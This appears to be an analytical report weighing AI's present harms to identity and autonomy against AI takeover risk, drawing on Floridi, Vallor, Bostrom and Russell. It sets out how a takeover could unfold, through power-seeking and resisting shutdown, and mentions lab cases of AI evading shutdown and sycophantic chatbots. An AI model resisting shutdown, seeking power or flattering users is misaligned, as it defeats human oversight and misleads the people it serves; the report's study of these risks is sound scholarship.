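# Whether present harms of smart technologies to identity and self-understanding should take priority over AI takeover scenarios

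## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Philosophers of technology and people who work on AI policy disagree over whether the dangers that smart technologies already pose to identity and self-understanding should take priority over the danger of a future in which AI systems take power away from humans. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence Is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called any concern about superintelligence (a machine intellect far above the human one) "laughable". He wrote that what really matters is that ever-smarter technologies are changing how people think of themselves, the world and each other.

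Floridi claims both that AI takeover is not worth worrying about and that the effects of smart technologies on self-understanding are, and either claim can be true without the other. Someone can dismiss takeover and still care nothing for self-understanding. Floridi calls such people AItheists and gives the example of the philosopher John Searle, who argues that computers only manipulate symbols, so there is no real AI to worry about. Someone else might dismiss takeover and put famine first, which Floridi himself lists among the real evils that talk of superintelligence pushes out of mind. A person can also think that phones and feeds have deeply altered how people see themselves, consider this important, and still fear takeover. The effect of a chess program on human pride is not evidence about whether people could control a later and much stronger system.

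Even together, the two claims don't quite establish which danger should take priority. That also requires comparing how bad each danger is, how likely it is, and how much anyone can do about it.

### Smart technologies, autonomy and takeover

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, likes the word "smart" because it avoids the argument over whether machines think. She asks instead how far a device can respond to its surroundings without human intervention. An ordinary thermostat reads the temperature and switches on the heating, so it has minimal agency, but it learns nothing and she would not call it smart. A smart thermostat builds a profile of its owner and adapts to it. Hildebrandt asks "smart for whom?" because this may serve the owner or whoever profits from the data.

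She distinguishes three levels. Logic-based systems, such as a fraud detector with a fixed decision tree, follow rules that a developer wrote in advance. Machine-learning systems, such as face recognition and voice assistants, get better at a task by finding statistical patterns in data. In multi-agent systems, many programs interact, each with its own goal, and the system as a whole can behave in ways that don't follow from any single program. Her example is the smart home, which is more a place people live in than a device.

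In this report, smart technologies are digital systems that sense, classify, predict or respond to people and adapt to them. They include recommendation feeds, chatbots and AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal with the tools they have), but not plain thermostats. The same AI agent can therefore be relevant to both sides of the dispute, because it can change how its user sees herself and might one day escape control.

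"Autonomy" means different things for machines and people. In Hildebrandt's sense, a machine is autonomous if it pursues a goal without its designer intervening, which she says has nothing to do with moral autonomy. A person is autonomous if they govern their beliefs and choices by reasons they can recognise as their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, divides personal autonomy into authenticity, agency and competence. Authenticity is having values and motives that are one's own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, which means understanding, planning and self-regulation. If a deceptive advertisement made a man want a new car, he falls short on authenticity even if he is perfectly free to buy it. If he can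 no longer work out, without asking an assistant, whether he can afford the car, he lacks competence.

A takeover scenario is a future in which AI systems gain power against human wishes and humans cannot take it back. Safety researchers more often speak of "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses that term for any scenario in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes takeovers, in which the systems actively undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals, but also cases in which people passively cede control, which are not takeovers in the plain sense.

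Passive ceding could count as either a harm to the self or a loss of control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, has a category for it called "loss of human agency and autonomy". People delegate key decisions to AI systems and end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or mentally enfeebled. That resembles a harm to the self. Yet one of the experts, writing anonymously, suspected that it would come about through millions of interacting AI agents that humans lose track of, which resembles a loss of control. Some of the disagreement about priority may therefore be about how to classify the same worry.

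An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI takeover is one of several possible existential risks. An engineered pandemic could end humanity without an AI takeover, and people could conceivably live on in comfort after one. Whether that comfortable future counts as existential depends on whether permanent loss of control is itself a loss of humanity's prospects, and most people who worry about takeover think it is. Existential risk can also build up through many smaller harms instead of arriving as a single event, and this is called accumulative risk.

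### Three senses of identity

"Identity" can mean being the same person over time, as in the old puzzles about whether you are the person you were last year, and whether you would still be that person if surgeons moved your brain to another body. Floridi (2011), in *The Informational Nature of Personal Identity*, argues that such questions have no answer until somebody says what the answer is for. For example, a hospital that has become a school is the same building to someone who needs directions, but a different one to someone who wants to know what goes on inside.

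Narrative identity is the account of their own life and character that a person uses to make sense of past actions and decide what to do next. The idea belongs to a philosophical approach, associated with Marya Schechtman, which holds that people make a self by telling a life story, alone or with others. For example, a woman who thinks of herself as someone who finishes what she starts will use that description to interpret her past, and will probably also finish her degree because of it.

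Social identity is who others take a person to be. Floridi illustrates it with Proust's remark that other people's thoughts create our social personality. Digital systems now help create it too. A credit model, a dating app and an advertising profile each sort a person into a type, and the person is then treated accordingly, often without knowing it.

These senses feed into each other. In an extract from his book *The Fourth Revolution*, which Salon published as *The Facebook-ification of everything* (2014), Floridi traces the route. If people say you are confident, and you want them to see you that way, you are more likely to think of yourself as confident, and so you may become confident. Change the network of people and information around someone, and the social self changes first, then the self-conception, then the character. (He uses "personal identity" there for who a person actually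 is, which can mislead a reader who expects the puzzle about brains.)

The dispute about priority concerns narrative and social identity. Nobody in the dispute claims that reading a news feed makes someone a numerically different person, so the rest of this report can leave out the puzzles about sameness over time.

Self-understanding is a person's, or humanity's, picture of what they are, what they value and what they can do. Floridi's 2015 claim is mostly about humanity. He argues that Copernicus moved us from the centre of the universe, Darwin from the centre of the living world, Freud from the centre of rationality, and Turing from the centre of the world of information. But most of the harms that doctors, parents and lawmakers discuss happen to individuals. Evidence that some people have formed unhealthy attachments to chatbots doesn't show that humanity has misunderstood itself, and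 a change in humanity's view of itself as large as the one Darwin caused could leave most people's mental health unaffected.

### When a change is a harm

A technology can change a person's self-understanding without clearly harming them. For example, a man who sees his skill at chess as proof of a good mind might stop seeing it that way after losing to his phone every evening. He may not enjoy the change, but his new picture of himself is arguably more accurate than the old one.

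Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot praises it. Chatbots are known to be prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The woman comes to see herself as a gifted entrepreneur, stops asking the friends who had doubts, and gives up her job. This is a harm even though she found the experience pleasant throughout.

So discomfort is a poor test of harm. A better one starts from the remark in the *Salon* extract that our self-conceptions should stay close to, and be informed by, who we really are. By that standard, a technology harms self-understanding when it makes people's self-conceptions less accurate. With autonomy in mind, I would add that it also does harm when it leaves people less able to correct them for themselves.

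*The self-fulfilling prophesy*, an essay on customisation from the Frankfurt gallery Schirn, describes how that second kind of harm could happen. Technologies that began by identifying who we are may come to define us, so that we become the person the profile describes "and do not change".

In his 2015 sentence, Floridi mentions "huge effects" but doesn't say whether they are bad. A year earlier he was fairly cheerful about them because he thought social media gave people more say over their social selves. Anyone who wants to put harms to the self first therefore has to show that these effects are harmful, since Floridi's contrast doesn't establish it.

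### Priority of what, and how much

People who say that one danger should take priority may mean priority in public attention, in research money and talent, in legislation, or in moral weight. Public attention is the time that newspapers, voters and politicians give to a subject. It is limited on any given day, though alarm about one AI danger might also make people readier to hear about another. The dangers compete more plainly for research money and talent, because a dollar or a working year spent on one can't be spent on the other. One statute can deal with both dangers, but parliamentary time and political will are scarce. Moral weight is how much a harm would matter if it happened. It isn't limited in this way, so giving great weight to extinction doesn't reduce the weight given to a teenager's loneliness.

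A lot of confusion comes from mixing up these senses of "priority". "Extinction would be worse" is a claim about moral weight, and it doesn't settle who should get the next research grant. The distraction argument is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention, money or law away from harms AI does now. It concerns only things in limited supply.

Priority can also be absolute or marginal. Absolute priority means addressing one problem before doing any work on the other. Priority at the margin concerns only where the next dollar or hour should go, given what everyone else is already doing. Suppose a funder splits a budget B, giving x to work on harms to the self and B − x to work on takeover, which do V(x) and W(B − x) of good. If each extra dollar in a field does less good than the one before, and the best split gives something to both fields, then at that split another dollar would do equal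 good in either, V′(x) = W′(B − x). Absolute priority for the self is the extreme case, in which even the first dollar for work on takeover would do less good than the last dollar for work on the self.

Because of this difference, someone who thinks takeover is by far the worse outcome can still give the next dollar to a study of teenagers and chatbots, if takeover research already has most of the money it can use. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reasoned this way, calling loss of human agency and autonomy a top concern partly because it would be "highly neglected" over the next five years, while the chances to avoid the worst outcomes might all fall within those years. Floridi, by contrast, comes close to giving present harms absolute priority for attention, since he ends by advising readers to look at the quarrel over true AI and move on.

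There are three positions on this question. On the present-first view, harms being done now, here those to identity and self-understanding, should get attention and resources before takeover scenarios. On the takeover-first view, preventing takeover should come first because the loss would be total and irreversible. On the both-together view, the two concerns need not compete. The absolute versions of the present-first and takeover-first views are incompatible, but when the question is only where additional resources should go, their supporters can agree about this year's budget and disagree about next year's.

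### Why "present against future" is a poor label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that describing debates like this one as being between people who care about the present and people who care about the future conflates four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are.

Timing does not neatly separate harms to the self from AI takeover. A child may grow up confiding in a chatbot that exists today, but the effect on her life story may show only decades later. There is also already some evidence bearing on takeover. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

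The label also leads people to answer arguments that nobody made. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon.

On their account, the camps differ perhaps above all in how they weigh certainty against extremity. Some researchers prefer problems they can see and understand, while others accept more speculation in order to work on problems that could be enormous. Floridi fits the first group, because he objects that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence. His objection is about certainty and doesn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive. The camps also differ in their values, since some people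 think we owe more to those alive today or to the worst off, and in their beliefs about whether early work on advanced AI can achieve anything. But two people who agreed on how likely each harm was would have much less to argue about.

Present harms are also partly uncertain. The United Nations panel links sycophantic chatbots to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths, but it lists the effects of AI on human flourishing and autonomy among the subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It describes the existing evidence as snapshots, such as case studies and engagement figures, that do not capture how the effects add up over time.

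## The case for putting effects on the self first

Floridi reaches his claim about the self by arguing against the fear of superintelligence. He calls the people who fear it Singularitarians, after the "singularity", the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In the 2015 essay, he ascribes three dogmas to them: that some form of superintelligence will probably arrive in the foreseeable future, that it may well come to dominate humanity, and that people alive now have a primary responsibility to prevent it or make it benign.

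In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) reworked the essay and loosened the first dogma, so that a Singularitarian need only think superintelligence "likely or at least not impossible". Floridi doesn't think it impossible either, so by this wording he and his opponents disagree about how much attention a mere possibility deserves.

### Possible but not plausible

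Floridi accepts that people would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, but adds that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. Conditional statements like these can be true without giving anyone a reason to expect the condition to be met.

Floridi also accepts that superintelligence could appear, in the sense that the idea contains no contradiction, but he thinks this is a very weak "could". He likens it to a man saying that he could be the first immortal human. Unlike people in Japan who say that there could be an earthquake, the man has no grounds for his claim and shouldn't plan his life around it. In the 2022 version, Floridi borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a tiny china teapot orbiting the sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody can disprove that the teapot exists, but that is no reason to believe in it. So he puts the burden of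 proof on the believers, who would have to point to something in computer science as we know it that makes superintelligence even remotely plausible.

Believers mostly point to recent progress, and Floridi has two answers. The first, from his *Financial Times* column *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (Floridi, 2016), is that today's smart technologies are no more a step towards real AI than climbing a tree is a step towards the moon. The second is that growth which looks exponential may flatten out. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which calculated from the weight gain of farmed turkeys since 1929 that they would be as big as people in 150 years.

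The column drew an angry reply. The Next Web's *Just because robots can't enslave us today* (2016) argued mainly that what hasn't happened yet may still happen, which Floridi never denied. Stuart Russell made a better objection, which Simeone (2022) cites in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, her comparison of Floridi with Nick Bostrom. Russell noted that Leo Szilárd conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than twenty-four hours after the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared that extracting atomic energy would never be feasible. Floridi's objection that nobody has any idea how to build superintelligence would have applied equally well to the chain reaction the day before.

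The Rutherford story shows that expert ignorance is poor evidence that something won't happen, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming. Floridi recalls a colleague who made a similar argument about flight, which people once thought impossible. Floridi replies that one could use the same reasoning to predict immortality.

In the 2022 version, Floridi criticises experts who say that superintelligence is "not yet" possible, or not for a long time, because if that were true, "we should panic. Immediately." He thinks that, to the best of our knowledge, it will never happen. His case for putting the self first depends on this claim, because a reader who gives takeover even a few per cent chance could agree with everything he says about the self and still, by his own reasoning, put takeover first.

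### The fourth revolution

Instead of superintelligence, Floridi points to a change that he thinks is already under way. Machines now do many tasks better than people do, without any intelligence. He compares them to a dishwasher, which gets the plates clean but not in the way a person would. They succeed partly because they process enormous amounts of data and partly because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. Carmakers, for example, build an artificial environment around each robot so that it can't easily fail. Floridi argues that people have similarly wrapped the whole world in devices, sensors and data, so programs that understand nothing can land an aircraft or find the best price for a fridge.

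He calls this the fourth revolution in our self-understanding, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. People thought they were smart because they could play chess, but a phone now plays better than a master. They also thought they were free because they could buy whatever they wished, but devices "as thick as a plank" now predict what they will buy.

This is also why Floridi is impatient with the AItheists. He agrees that computers only manipulate symbols, but thinks they are wrong to conclude that nothing important is happening. In his view, social media has changed what people mean by friendship, and arguments over privacy and online identity have changed how they see themselves, whether or not any machine can think. When Searle reviewed Floridi's book on the subject, he took Floridi for a believer in true AI. Floridi called this nonsense and said he agreed with much of Searle's view.

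But none of this is a harm yet. If accuracy is the standard, losing a false belief about what chess proves is a gain, just as learning from Copernicus and Darwin was. Floridi calls the machines' abilities "humbling", but humbling people who were vain does not really injure them. Simeone notes that Searle wrote in the same review that Floridi "celebrates the revolution".

### Where Floridi finds a harm

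Floridi comes closer to describing a harm in an interview from his Oxford years, Conditio Humana's *Technology, AI and ethics*. He gives the example of two friends choosing a restaurant, one of whom likes Chinese food and the other Italian. They used to have to settle the matter between them, which gave them a little practice in fairness and tolerance. If an app picks the restaurant, both are happy but they miss that practice. Floridi worries that people will lose moral skill this way, much as a driver who always follows the navigator may lose the ability to read a map. He also asks whether a person whom AI systems constantly push and nudge has become "just one more gear in the mechanism". In Immanuel Kant's terms, others would be treating that person merely as a means.

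This is a harm by the standard above, since the friends end up less able to govern their own choices. It is a small one as he tells it, and he says he doesn't want to make it a big deal. In the same interview, he welcomes some automation on moral grounds. If a person spends all day making one repetitive movement, their employer is already using them as a mere means, and a machine that takes over the job ends that.

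By 2025 he was gloomier. In a conversation with two philosophers of AI, published in English by Public Seminar, he said that AI challenges both who people are, through their data and profiles, and what they can do and why they are really doing it. He argued that the companies that undermined privacy are now undermining autonomy, and that they answer only to the markets and face little competition. He fears a future like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* more than one like George Orwell's *1984*. In the society he fears, people contentedly consume while somebody else decides what they eat, what they enjoy and whom they befriend.

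His view of superintelligence hadn't softened. When Vilaça, Karasinski and Candiotto asked him in *Reflections on the future of artificial intelligence* (2024) whether generative AI had changed his view of the three dogmas, he replied that the problem had only got worse, because each new success convinces more people that the singularity is near. He said a chess program will beat anybody, but if the building catches fire it will go on playing until it burns. In the *Public Seminar* conversation, he likened the singularity to astrology and recommended making fun of it, because serious debate would give it undeserved credibility.

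He argued for this on the grounds that people who come to believe AI will run the world may stop thinking critically. On his view, then, the fear of takeover itself helps erode autonomy. But ridiculing an idea is an odd way to protect critical thinking, since people who drop a belief because others mocked it aren't responding to reasons.

### Vallor on calling machines superhuman

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also thinks that talk of superintelligence does harm. Her main argument in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* is that when people call AI "superhuman", they narrow their idea of what a human is.

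She begins with the word "superhuman", which means human, only more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as well as flies, whereas nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning people. Today's AI systems, she holds, have no consciousness, no feelings and no sense of their place in the world. To call them superhuman, people have to drop those things from their idea of a human and keep only the ability to complete tasks, which the machines do well.

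She sees this happening in the definitions AI researchers use. For decades they aimed to build a machine with a mind equal to a human one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio now defines superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work", a measure by which spending the day playing with a child does not count as intelligent.

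The reduced picture then spreads, according to Vallor. When she tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone will probably reply in complete seriousness, "But so are we." At a conference in September 2023, she asked Bengio how a faster problem-solver without empathy or self-reflection could count as more than human. He asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She doesn't find that view of the brain absurd, but she was shocked that he wouldn't grant that human intelligence goes well beyond what the tools do. An autumn 2026 essay in Prospect quotes the practical conclusion she draws in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), that when you are a faulty machine, you look for a better one.

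Vallor and Floridi agree that machines understand nothing, but Floridi describes a revolution that corrects a mistake people made about themselves, while Vallor describes a change that introduces one. Vallor's is therefore the clearer case of harm, if she is right about what humans are. Floridi objects to talk of AI takeover mainly because he thinks it wastes attention. Vallor would object even if attention were unlimited, and her objection applies just as much to enthusiasts who promise superhuman tutors as to people who fear superhuman enemies.

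However, it gives little support to the claim that the self should come *before* takeover. Vallor agrees with Bengio that building unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that better governance of it is urgent. She says only that people can argue for this without the word "superhuman". A takeover researcher could therefore meet her objection by choosing another word. A takeover also wouldn't require machines to be more than human in her sense. A system with no inner life might be dangerous enough if it outperformed people at hacking, persuasion and planning.

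Her evidence is also thin, mostly what people have told her at lectures and online. And she thinks people may respond to the damage by repairing it. In an example she takes from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, the microwave oven had nearly displaced home cooking when people began to prize cooking again as a creative and social practice. AI could likewise lead people to prize the parts of human life that it can't reproduce. If she's right about that, the harm is real but perhaps less urgent than an irreversible one.

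### Critics with other present harms in mind

Many people who want present dangers to come first aren't talking about identity. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) reports that the editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks". The contrast is between present and future risks, and harms to the self have no special place in it. A week later the *Washington Post* published a similar piece, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes as calling existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical".

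In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connelly criticise the editorial as a serious failure of judgement. They argue that we expect influential actors to consider the consequences of being wrong, and that the leading scientific journal hadn't. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the risk is small but real. It doesn't persuade Floridi, who says the same "better safe than sorry" logic would have you carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. The consequences of an error matter only if there's some appreciable chance of making it, so the disagreement comes back to how plausible a takeover is.

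In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) treat fairness as the neglected issue. They want societies to share AI's risks and benefits fairly and to avoid leaving historically disadvantaged groups behind in the move to AI-centred societies. They compare alarm about AI to a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare concludes that the earth is ending, and a stampede follows. They argue that people give existential risk disproportionate weight because it makes headlines.

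They also criticize longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They point out that its best-known defenders are a narrow group, mostly Western and male, who claim to represent all humanity. They add that if AI ended humanity, the people who would then never be born would not have been wronged. This last point works only against arguments that rest on future generations. A takeover within the next few decades would affect people alive now, who would certainly have grounds for complaint.

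Jecker and colleagues ultimately recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, rather than putting present harms first. They also suggest how to reduce that risk. In the standard formula, risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability, so developers can lower it by building a safety culture, designing safety in early, or preparing for crises. Their position is closer to the view that both problems should be addressed together than to Floridi's.

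The argument revived in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The *Prospect* essay responds by listing risks that are already evident: low-quality AI-generated content, theft of intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres, lost jobs, and the power a few companies gain from society's infatuation with AI. It also discusses identity, drawing on Vallor, but as one concern among many.

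*The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, published in The Nation, treats killing in war as the present harm. Its main example is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to 2024 reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The article argues that such systems do their damage by obeying orders, and concludes that the real threat right now is "not the destruction of human agency" but the way AI amplifies people's worst tendencies. If "agency" here means personal autonomy, the article rejects the case for putting effects on the self first. If it means humanity's control over machines, the conclusion doesn't concern the self. The article also concedes that nobody can completely dismiss the researchers' fears, and it calls for nationalised AI companies and an international non-proliferation system.

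These critics agree with Floridi that takeover scenarios get too much attention, but most of them would focus instead on issues other than effects on the self.

### The combined case

None of these writers states a complete argument for putting effects on the self first. A defender could assemble one from what they say:

1. Smart technologies are already harming people's self-understanding and autonomy.
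2. The harm reaches very many people.
3. People can reduce it now, with means they already have.
4. It damages the faculties with which people judge every other risk, including takeover.
5. So it should get attention and resources before the other risks do.

Whether premise 1 is true is largely a question for experiments. On premise 2, Floridi observes in the *Conditio Humana* interview that a recommendation system affects thousands of people at once, mostly in the same way. He adds that they rarely notice. People at a conference, for example, may say they haven't dealt with any AI, even though they watched what Netflix suggested. But wide reach isn't the same as serious harm, since a very slight effect on a billion people might matter less than a grave one on a thousand.

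Premise 3 looks plausible because companies designed these systems and can redesign them. A developer can train a chatbot to flatter its users less without first solving a deep scientific problem. But the word "now" in the premise may be optimistic. Floridi puts his hopes in the European Union and praises it for being able to work on legislation that takes five, six or even ten years. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within the same ten years would say that work on takeover can't wait for such legislation.

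The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which makes good judgement a precondition for dealing with everything else. Premises 1 to 3 are also true of air pollution, so they can't explain why the self should come first. A voter who has got used to an assistant that always agrees with him will be worse at judging both climate policy and warnings about AI. A safety engineer with the same habit could be too easily persuaded that her own system is safe.

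A little arithmetic shows how much this premise can do. Let T be the expected loss from takeover (its probability times how bad it would be) and R the expected loss from all other dangers. Suppose that a given sum spent on protecting people's judgement would cut every one of these losses by a fraction s, while the same sum spent directly on preventing takeover would cut T alone by a fraction t. Spending on judgement does more good when

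s(T + R) > tT.

If Floridi is right that T is practically zero, any improvement in judgement meets the condition. If T is far larger than R, as those who put takeover first believe, the condition becomes roughly s > t, so protecting judgement would have to reduce the risk of takeover more than direct work on takeover does. This is possible, since better judgement among lawmakers and engineers might achieve a lot, but nobody cited here has tried to show it.

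Premise 4 is also limited to harms that affect people's reasoning, such as flattery, manipulation and the loss of skills. A chess player with wounded pride can still read a report on AI safety, and a person with an unwelcome advertising profile can think as clearly as before. If the case for putting the self first rests on premise 4, it leaves out much of what Floridi means by the fourth revolution.

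Things other than smart technologies also damage judgement. Floridi's list of evils includes ignorance, so a defender of putting effects on the self first would need to show that redesigning chatbots improves people's judgement more than spending the same money on schools.

People who would put takeover first also have a precondition argument. Good judgement is no use to people who are dead or have permanently lost the power to act on it. Which precondition should come first then depends on timing. If takeover is decades away, there's time to protect judgement and use it, but if it might come within a few years, public judgement could improve too late to help.

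### Floridi's list of real evils

Floridi's argument that takeover is a distraction also counts against putting effects on the self first, because the problems he considers more pressing are not effects on the self. He calls takeover a "rich-world preoccupation" of people who forget what is really oppressing humanity, such as environmental disasters, financial crises, religious intolerance, terrorism, famine and poverty. In 2022 he called climate change our biggest existential threat and cited UNICEF and the World Health Organization on the 2.2 billion people without safely managed drinking water and the 4.2 billion without safely managed sanitation. In the 2024 interview he again named the lack of clean water as the real existential risk.

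A family that has to boil its water would presumably put that problem ahead of both AI takeover and the effect on human pride of a phone that plays chess well. Several of Floridi's examples of changed self-understanding come from comfortable lives: a new fridge, a film on Netflix, two friends choosing between Chinese and Italian food. If a worry doesn't deserve attention because rich people have it and poor people have worse problems, then the worry about identity doesn't deserve attention either.

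Read charitably, Floridi avoids this problem. When he writes that the effect on self-understanding is "what really matters", he may mean only that it is what matters *about AI*, and he can then agree that clean water matters more than either self-understanding or takeover. But then he can't use clean water to argue against giving takeover priority. He would have to show that AI's effects on the self matter more than takeover does, and his only support for that is the claim that takeover is practically impossible.

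Floridi doesn't consistently put the self first. The Next Web complained in 2016 that he told readers to focus on AI's "actual challenges" without saying what they were. In 2022 he named five: AI should be environmentally friendly, treat people as ends, benefit everyone as it destroys and creates jobs, use its predictive power to serve freedom and autonomy, and make us more human. At least two of these concern the self, but he calls all five equally important.

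Simeone gives his position some support by reading it through the idea of "slow violence", the literary scholar Rob Nixon's term for harm that builds up gradually and out of sight. Such harm gets less attention than volcanoes and burning towers. An intelligence explosion likewise makes a more gripping story than the slow weakening of judgement, so people may well underrate the latter. This is a reason to look harder for slow harms, but it doesn't show how large they are. Simeone's own examples, the biases of an early language model and of Google's search suggestions, concern fairness more than identity.

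Someone who puts effects on the self first might also fall back on the argument that an extra dollar might do more good there than in clean water, because governments and charities have worked on clean water for a long time, while the effect of chatbots on people's judgement is a new subject. That could well be true, but people who work on AI takeover can make the same argument about their own field.

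## The case for putting takeover first

People who put takeover first give four reasons: the problem is neglected, the loss would be very large, nobody could undo it, and there may be little time to prevent it. These reasons matter little unless AI systems could take power, so the case begins with an account of how that would happen.

### How a takeover could come about

Two well-known versions of this account are *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows:

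1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. Russell recalls King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat his food.
2. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay in operation, gather resources, improve its abilities and keep its goal unchanged. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, because these things are useful means whatever the final goal is.
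3. A system that can improve its own intelligence may also get better at improving it, and so leave humans far behind in a short time. I. J. Good described this process in 1965.
4. People put the system to work, notice that it isn't doing what they meant, and try to switch it off or change its goal. By step 2, it has a reason to resist.
5. A system that is much better than people at planning, persuasion and finding weaknesses can foresee their attempts and defeat them, so they never regain control.

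An AI system could try to take control without hating people. A program that schedules a hospital's operations can't schedule anything once it is off, which is enough to give it a reason to stay on. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about such dangers. In remarks reproduced in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he said that a system able to set its own sub-goals will quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good sub-goal". It wouldn't need a body, because it could talk people into acting for it. He compared those people to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise he could have neither.

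Step 2 shows only that many goals give a system some reason to keep power, not that this reason outweighs all others. A system that has to finish one report by Friday, for example, gains little from controlling the electricity grid. But the United Nations panel recorded laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, which suggests that this reason sometimes outweighs others on a small scale. Step 3 is probably the most speculative, but the argument does not need it, because steps 4 and 5 would still apply if developers gradually made systems more capable than the people overseeing them.

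Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a much bleaker version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Soares argued that current AI systems are "grown not crafted", which makes them unpredictable and hard to control. If so, developers are worse off than Midas, because they can't reliably give a system even a badly chosen goal.

According to a review in Lawfare, the book gives several reasons to expect superintelligence: some AI companies openly plan to build it and have strong profit motives, AI systems could automate AI research, and no law of physics prevents it, just as none prevented aeroplanes. Floridi replies to the comparison with flight that the same reasoning would predict immortality. His reply applies only to the point about physics, not to the companies' plans or the automation of research.

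### Only one attempt

Airlines learn from crashes and write the lessons into cockpit checklists. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, nobody could do the same. Swoboda and colleagues credit Bostrom, the philosopher Toby Ord in *The Precipice* (2020), and others with the point that humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) to flying a Mars probe that fell silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours during the flight, and that these exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers build each probe specially for its mission, so something new can go wrong each time.

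AI developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, but the lessons will help only if a system strong enough to take over fails in similar ways. A LessWrong reader of the essay described, rather sarcastically, the usual complaint that talk of a "critical first try" misleads people about how much they can learn from earlier failures. The complaint has some force, since engineers who lose a probe can build another, and AI developers will probably see many weaker systems misbehave before they build one that could take over. But a system that can't win has little to gain from resisting, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system that can win will behave.

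If two harms are equally bad and people can repair only one of them later, it makes sense to prevent the irreversible one first. This favours putting takeover first only if the chance to prevent it is running out. The death of the sun will also be irreversible, but it is too far off to take priority over present harms.

So the argument depends on how soon takeover could happen. In May 2023, Hinton said the risk was close enough to justify working very hard and spending a lot of resources "right now" (Fortune, 2023). He guessed, "without much confidence", that AI would become smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years, and took this uncertainty as a reason to start worrying immediately. Starting now makes sense if preparation takes decades, but less sense if nobody can do useful work until the dangerous systems are better understood.

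Hinton also argued from neglect. He told PBS that many other people already talked about fake news, job losses, bias and discrimination, and that he wanted to talk about takeover. This is a good reason for one scientist to choose a subject, but it can go out of date. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could quote praise for their book from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, on their web page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*. They wrote on the same page that officials who shared their concerns could not solve the problem unless far more officials got involved, so a subject can evidently become respectable and still get much less effort than it needs.

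### Future generations or people alive now

The size of the loss from a takeover depends on which people one counts. If it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived, even a small reduction in risk can seem to outweigh any present harm. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group critical of longtermism, says longtermists value lowering the probability of extinction more than building a hospital. On this view, a takeover in 2200 would also be nearly as bad as one next year.

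Others who put takeover first count only people alive now. Soares told The Spectator that, by his best guess, someone born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate from high school. This version of the argument depends much more on how likely a takeover is and when it would happen, because an adult alive today has little personal stake in a takeover in 2200.

Counting future generations can also give more weight to harms to the self. If people spent centuries passing on a false picture of what humans are, it would affect far more people than use chatbots today. Longtermism gives priority to harms that last, so anyone using it to put takeover first would have to show that harms to the self don't last.

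### How much evidence a very large risk needs

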